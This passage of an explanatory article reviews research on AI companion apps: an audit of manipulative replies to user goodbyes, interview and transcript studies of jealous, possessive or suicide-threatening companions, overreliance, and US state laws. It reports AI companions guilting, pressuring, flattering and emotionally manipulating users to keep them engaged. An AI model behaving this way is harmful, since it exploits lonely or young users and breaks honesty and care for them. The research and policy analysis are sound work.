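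To see how apps use that chance, the team tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. The AI model GPT-4o, posing as a human user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The team did this 200 times for each app, 1,200 in total, and two researchers classified the replies.

PolyBuzz's replies were manipulative 59% of the time, Talkie's 57%, Replika's 31%, Character.AI's 26.5% and Chai's 13.5%, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. Flourish, a wellness app, produced no manipulative replies. The two researchers' agreement on nearly every reply shows only that they applied their categories consistently. Someone who considers "You're leaving already?" harmless would arrive at a lower figure, because replies of that kind were the most common.

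The table combines the audit with two of the team's experiments. In the first, people received one of these replies after a real chat with the chatbot Jessie. In the second, 1,137 adults read an exchange from an imaginary app that contained one of the replies, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds people stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
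|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | – | 16 | 46 |
| User is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 48 |
| Companion will suffer | 21% | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 20% | 55 | 60 |
| Hint of something still to come | 16% | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint, such as grabbing an arm | 13% | 63 | 74 |
| Goodbye ignored | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

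All five tactics the team tested kept people longer than an ordinary farewell did. The study's best-known figure, a 14-fold increase in engagement, refers to the number of messages sent, not time. People sent an average of about 0.25 more messages after an ordinary farewell and 3.6 after the hint.

The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back, and in 75% the person repeated that they were leaving. In 43% the person was polite about it. One person offered to come back after eight that evening, even though the chatbot had just "grabbed" them. In another experiment, with 1,160 adults, the hint made people more curious but no more likely to expect to enjoy continuing the conversation. This supports calling the tactic manipulative by the researchers' own standard.

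The experiments are less realistic in how conversations end. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to after a set time, rather than for reasons of their own. They could stay for at most ten more minutes, so the experiments couldn't show whether a companion's reply to a goodbye sometimes restarts a conversation for an hour.

### What a manipulative goodbye costs

The time lost to these replies is probably small. Suppose Dana's five hours a week consist of 20 chats of 15 minutes, and she says goodbye at the end of half of them. At the audit's average rate, about four of those ten goodbyes would get a manipulative reply. Weighting the tactics by how common they were, each would keep her for about 40 seconds longer than an ordinary farewell:

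10 × 0.374 × 40 ≈ 150 seconds a week

That is less than 1% of the time she spends with Lin. Even if the true figure were several times higher, farewell messages could account for only a little of the time that users spend with companions instead of with other people.

A plea that delays Dana by half a minute may do more harm if it leaves her feeling responsible for Lin the next day, which De Freitas calls caregiving capture. Nobody has followed users for long enough to find out whether this happens. The audit also used new accounts and only four exchanges, so it shows only how these apps treat new users. Their replies to someone who has confided in a companion for a year could be gentler or more personal.

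In a 2026 summary of the research, De Freitas and colleagues report that curiosity is less likely to keep people from leaving if they think the message is manipulative. But hinting at something still to come made people no more likely to want to quit than an ordinary farewell did, which suggests that they seldom mind this tactic, even though it holds them longest.

### Companions that compete with people

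Chen and Hiniker studied more than goodbyes. For their September 2026 study, they interviewed 16 people from seven countries for an average of about an hour. Nearly all the participants were between 18 and 25 during their AI relationships. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats, so the researchers did not have to rely entirely on people's memories.

One woman's Character.AI companion gave jealous replies when she mentioned her boyfriend, so she began calling him her "boy best friend". When she visited him in another city, the app sent her notifications, including "why are you with a person and not me right now?" She disliked the notifications but was still in the AI relationship when she took part in the study.

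Another woman found her companion increasingly insulting and possessive. When she tried to break up, it replied that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it was not a real person, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship.

Other messages were gentler. When a third woman told her Replika that she wanted to go out and talk to people, it replied that this might be good for her, and that until then she would always have it. The reply encouraged her to meet people while keeping the companion available as a substitute. When she later decided to delete the app, its farewell made her reconsider. When she logged back in years afterwards for the study, it said it had missed her.

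The study shows that such messages appear in many apps, but not how often. The researchers recruited participants through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and approached some people who had already posted about their relationships. Participants chose which excerpts to share, and dramatic breakups are easier to remember than ordinary good nights.

The interviews also can't show whether jealous messages reduced anyone's contact with other people. The woman with the boyfriend still went to see him. According to Chen and Hiniker, a 2026 randomised trial by Jiang and colleagues, *Love, Actually?*, found that investing in an AI companion took time and energy from human relationships for some groups of people. That is more direct evidence of displacement than the interviews, though it concerns the relationship with the companion as a whole and not these tactics.

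### Overreliance in donated conversations

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied the user's side of these conversations. They define overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. They do not treat attachment as harmful in itself. They used earlier research to list 14 behaviours that may signal overreliance and, separately, 35 harms.

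The researchers applied the lists to 114 conversations that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated. Three to five researchers read each conversation, and the team kept only labels that a majority supported. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 conversations, or 63%. Harm connected to the AI appeared in 12, or 10.5%.

The most widespread of the 14 behaviours was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which included asking a chatbot about its "life as a spy", so the 63% does not mean that most users were overreliant. In 16 conversations, or 14%, users turned to the AI for emotional support in a way that the researchers labelled dependence. Only five included a suggestion that the user didn't need to talk to other people. Five conversations contained 61% of all the messages that showed any of these behaviours.

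Behaviours and harms often appeared together, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. Some of the overlap arises because "emotional dependence" is listed as a behaviour and "dependency" as a harm. The 12 cases also include people who came to the chatbot with serious troubles, such as a man who had just learned that his wife of 20 years was cheating on him.

The researchers recorded only one case of displacement of human relationships, but this is weak reassurance because a transcript shows displacement only if the user mentions it. They also left out 41 transcripts that were entirely role-play, since a character's words may not reflect the user's feelings. Excluding them makes sense for measuring reliance, but it may have removed many possessive companions of the kind Chen and Hiniker's participants described.

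One woman's case makes it harder to distinguish warmth from manipulation. She told her companion that she felt guilty for not making more time for it, though it had expressed only support and admiration. Removing pleas and guilt appeals from the app would not have prevented her guilt. But it would be hard to call the companion's kindness manipulative just because she felt guilty, since she might have felt the same about neglecting a kind friend.

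### Why companions produce these replies

Companies have a motive to keep users from leaving, because longer conversations can bring in more money. Flourish was the only app in the audit without manipulative replies. It is a public benefit corporation, which means it has a legal commitment to a social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time. But one app is a small comparison group, and Flourish also differs from the others in being built for mental health.

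Among the other five apps, the business model is a poor predictor of the results. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements, but PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulation and Chai had the lowest. The apps' tactics don't look carefully chosen for profit either. In the experiments, hinting at something still to come kept people longest and did not make them want to quit, so a company that had tested its replies would presumably favour it. But in the audit, pleas that the companion would suffer were more common, although they kept people for less than half as long and made them much keener to leave the app for good.

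Training could produce needy replies without anyone intending them. Developers often train models on people's ratings of replies, and a person may rate an affectionate message highly without considering whether it will keep her up too late. De Freitas and colleagues note that such training encourages flattery. This training explains excessive affection better than threats or attempts to restrain the user, because those annoy people. Models also learn from novels and scripts in which lovers beg each other to stay.

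Some evidence suggests that a companion can produce such lines without the company writing them. The man whose companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved was using ChatGPT, a general-purpose product. He had a romantic relationship with it, so the model may have been continuing the role he had given it.

Role-play probably explains some of the most extreme replies. *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* (Bhat, 2025) reports that searching Character.AI for "boyfriend" brings up popular characters such as "Murderer Boyfriend" and "Aggressive, possessive boyfriend". A user who picks one of these has asked for a character who objects when she leaves. The auditors chose popular characters at random on Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, so their sample probably included some like these.

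But role-play can't explain all of this behavior. The auditors made a new Replika profile for each conversation and did not ask for a possessive partner, yet nearly a third of its replies were manipulative. Choosing a character also doesn't mean agreeing to everything it does. Another user had based the companion that threatened suicide on a book character with a mental illness. The woman who dated it didn't know the book and at first thought the companion was a gentleman.

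Deliberate design is easiest to establish when the app does something a language model cannot do alone. A model can produce a jealous reply by accident, but it can't send a phone notification unless a developer has built that function. Noé Campo, who runs Seewa AI, openly described his system for emailing users who have stopped replying. Another of Chen and Hiniker's participants used an app whose companion would block her after arguments. Winning him back used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more. A developer must have built the limit on free messages, though the arguments could have come from the character.

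De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies they found come from training, developers' instructions or some unplanned effect. Outsiders could narrow this down by running the same model with and without an app's instructions, but companies rarely publish the model or the instructions. Internal documents could settle the question if a court ordered a company to hand them over.

The cause of these replies matters for blame, but less for what a company should do now. The audit has been public since August 2025, and each company can easily check how its own product responds when a user says goodbye. A company that leaves the replies in place is choosing to keep them, even if nobody there wrote them.

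### Does closeness make people easier to steer?

An attached user might follow her companion's advice about money or politics, or tell it things that somebody else can exploit. This is a larger worry than her staying in a chat for another minute, and it could happen without any change in how the companion talks. For example, Dana might buy a mattress because Lin recommended it, and never learn that the manufacturer had paid for the recommendation.

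Evidence supports parts of this. De Freitas and colleagues cite experiments in which people disclosed more to humanlike chatbots, trusted humanlike machines more and were more likely to comply with their requests. They also cite a study in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. So an AI can persuade people without forming a bond with them, and that persuasion can do good.

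In Nguyen and colleagues' data, companion users treated the AI's personal advice as trustworthy in 22 of the 114 conversations and let it judge emotionally important questions in 13. One woman relied so heavily on her companion's advice about her boyfriend that she said she would hold the companion responsible if they broke up badly. But people also follow advice from search engines and strangers, so these conversations don't show whether she would have trusted a chatbot less if she had felt nothing for it.

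It is unclear whether closeness adds to a companion's influence. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment with the hint, people stayed about as long whether they had chatted for 5 minutes or 15 beforehand. Ten extra minutes is too short to build a relationship, so this is weak evidence about committed users. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, warm versions of the AI shifted people's beliefs about whether AI is conscious, but nobody was trying to persuade them.

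None of these experiments made people feel closer to an AI and then tested whether it could sell them something, change their vote or obtain a secret. A future experiment could give participants a warm AI companion for a month, then have half get a recommendation from their own companion and half from an equally warm one they had never met. If more people followed their own companion's recommendation, the relationship would be the likely reason. Comparing a warm AI with a cold one would not separate the effect of the relationship from that of flattery, because the warm one might flatter people into agreeing.

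The case for concern differs between purchases, disclosure and politics. Companies already sell things inside the relationship, and an emotional appeal can be part of the sale, as in Muldoon and Parke's example of a voice message locked behind a payment. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants thought his companion was worth $40 partly because it seemed to share his experience of being autistic and misunderstood by his family. The companion had no family, so he was partly paying for an invented past. He also said it helped his mental health, and it may have.

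Users give companions plenty of private information. They disclosed details of their private lives in 35 of the conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied, and in the Character.AI panel survey, people who used chatbots most intensively confided in them more a year later. Attachment may lead people to confide, or the reverse. The company may learn who is lonely, who has lost a job and whose marriage is in trouble. A salesperson would find that information valuable, but these studies don't show any company using it to choose when or how to sell.

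There is the least evidence about whether companions can influence users' politics. The concern is based on two findings, that AI can change people's minds and that people trust their companions, but that trust might not make the AI more persuasive. A user who wants comfort could be annoyed when her companion brings up an election, as many people are when a friend does. Or she might be less suspicious of a view that came up naturally over several months than of an advertisement.

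### Complaints and lawsuits

Legal action against companion companies has so far dealt with manipulation mostly indirectly. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, describes a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator. The complaint is only an allegation, and the FTC does not have to act on it. Italy fined Replika's parent company under data protection law, so the fine did not establish whether the app's messages were manipulative.

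Mills also reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms. The best-known lawsuit of this kind is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from offline activities before he killed himself. Settlements compensate families without a court deciding whether the product caused the death.

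### What state laws require

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion chatbot laws that 12 American states had passed by September 2026. All 12 states require companies to disclose that users are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for responding when someone mentions suicide or self-harm. Ten add protections for minors, which generally include reasonable measures against manipulative engagement and emotional dependence. The exceptions were New York and Rhode Island, though New York passed a second law in October.

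| Law | In force from | Main rule on prolonging minors' use or attachment |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | November 2025 | None |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Suggest a break every three hours |
| Washington HB 2225 | 2027 | Take reasonable measures against techniques that prolong an emotional relationship |
| Oregon SB 1546 | 2027 | Prevent simulated romantic interest and emotional dependence |
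| New York, second law | January 2027 | Ban a dozen "unsafe" features |

Telling people that a companion is an AI does little to counter the tactics in the audit. Chen and Hiniker's participants knew they were talking to an AI, and participants in the farewell experiments knew that Jessie was a chatbot. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) points out that California's law lacks the stronger rules on manipulative engagement found in Washington and Oregon. A reminder to take a break might prompt a user to say goodbye, but California's law would not stop the app from pleading with them to stay.

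Washington's law addresses the problem much more directly. According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, the techniques it restricts for minors include building romantic bonds and soliciting purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". That seems to cover an app that charged a 16-year-old to make up with an angry companion. But legislators softened the rule before passing it. Washington State Legislature's *HB 2225*, the bill as introduced, required companies to prohibit such techniques, whereas the later *ESHB 2225* required them to "implement reasonable measures" to do so. A company could therefore argue that an occasional manipulative reply is not a breach.

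New York's second law addresses the audit's findings most directly. Its sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them and use guilt to keep them talking (Brinsa, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, 2026). The law bans features that suggest the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with a child, and restricts flattery (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). The state's attorney general can sue developers, and penalties could include shutting down the chatbot.

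Such a broad rule also has drawbacks. A chatbot that tells a child "I'm glad you asked" has arguably claimed an emotion. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that the wording raises questions about where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. A narrower rule against answering a goodbye with guilt, threats or invented needs would be easier to follow and check, but it would not cover the case of the woman who felt guilty after being treated only with kindness.

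Another weakness is that some of the laws may not cover general-purpose products. Most people in Britain who use AI for emotional support say they use these products, and the pattern may be similar in America. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* lists general virtual assistants among the exclusions from Washington's law, while Brinsa reads New York's definition as one that can include them. McQue's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products.

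Enforcement may become easier under a law California passed in September 2026, which requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits. An auditor could use De Freitas and colleagues' method, which needs only a few hundred scripted goodbyes per app, and repeat it after every update. Long conversations would be a better test than four exchanges, because the children who most need protection are probably those who have talked to a companion for months.

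The rules on manipulation mainly protect minors, whereas China's ban on inducing dependence also covers adults. There are reasons to give adults more freedom, including to choose a possessive character. But everyone in Chen and Hiniker's study was at least 18 during the relationship, including the woman whose companion threatened suicide. If the app had known her age, most of these state laws would have required it to tell her she was talking to an AI, but would still have allowed it to beg her to stay.
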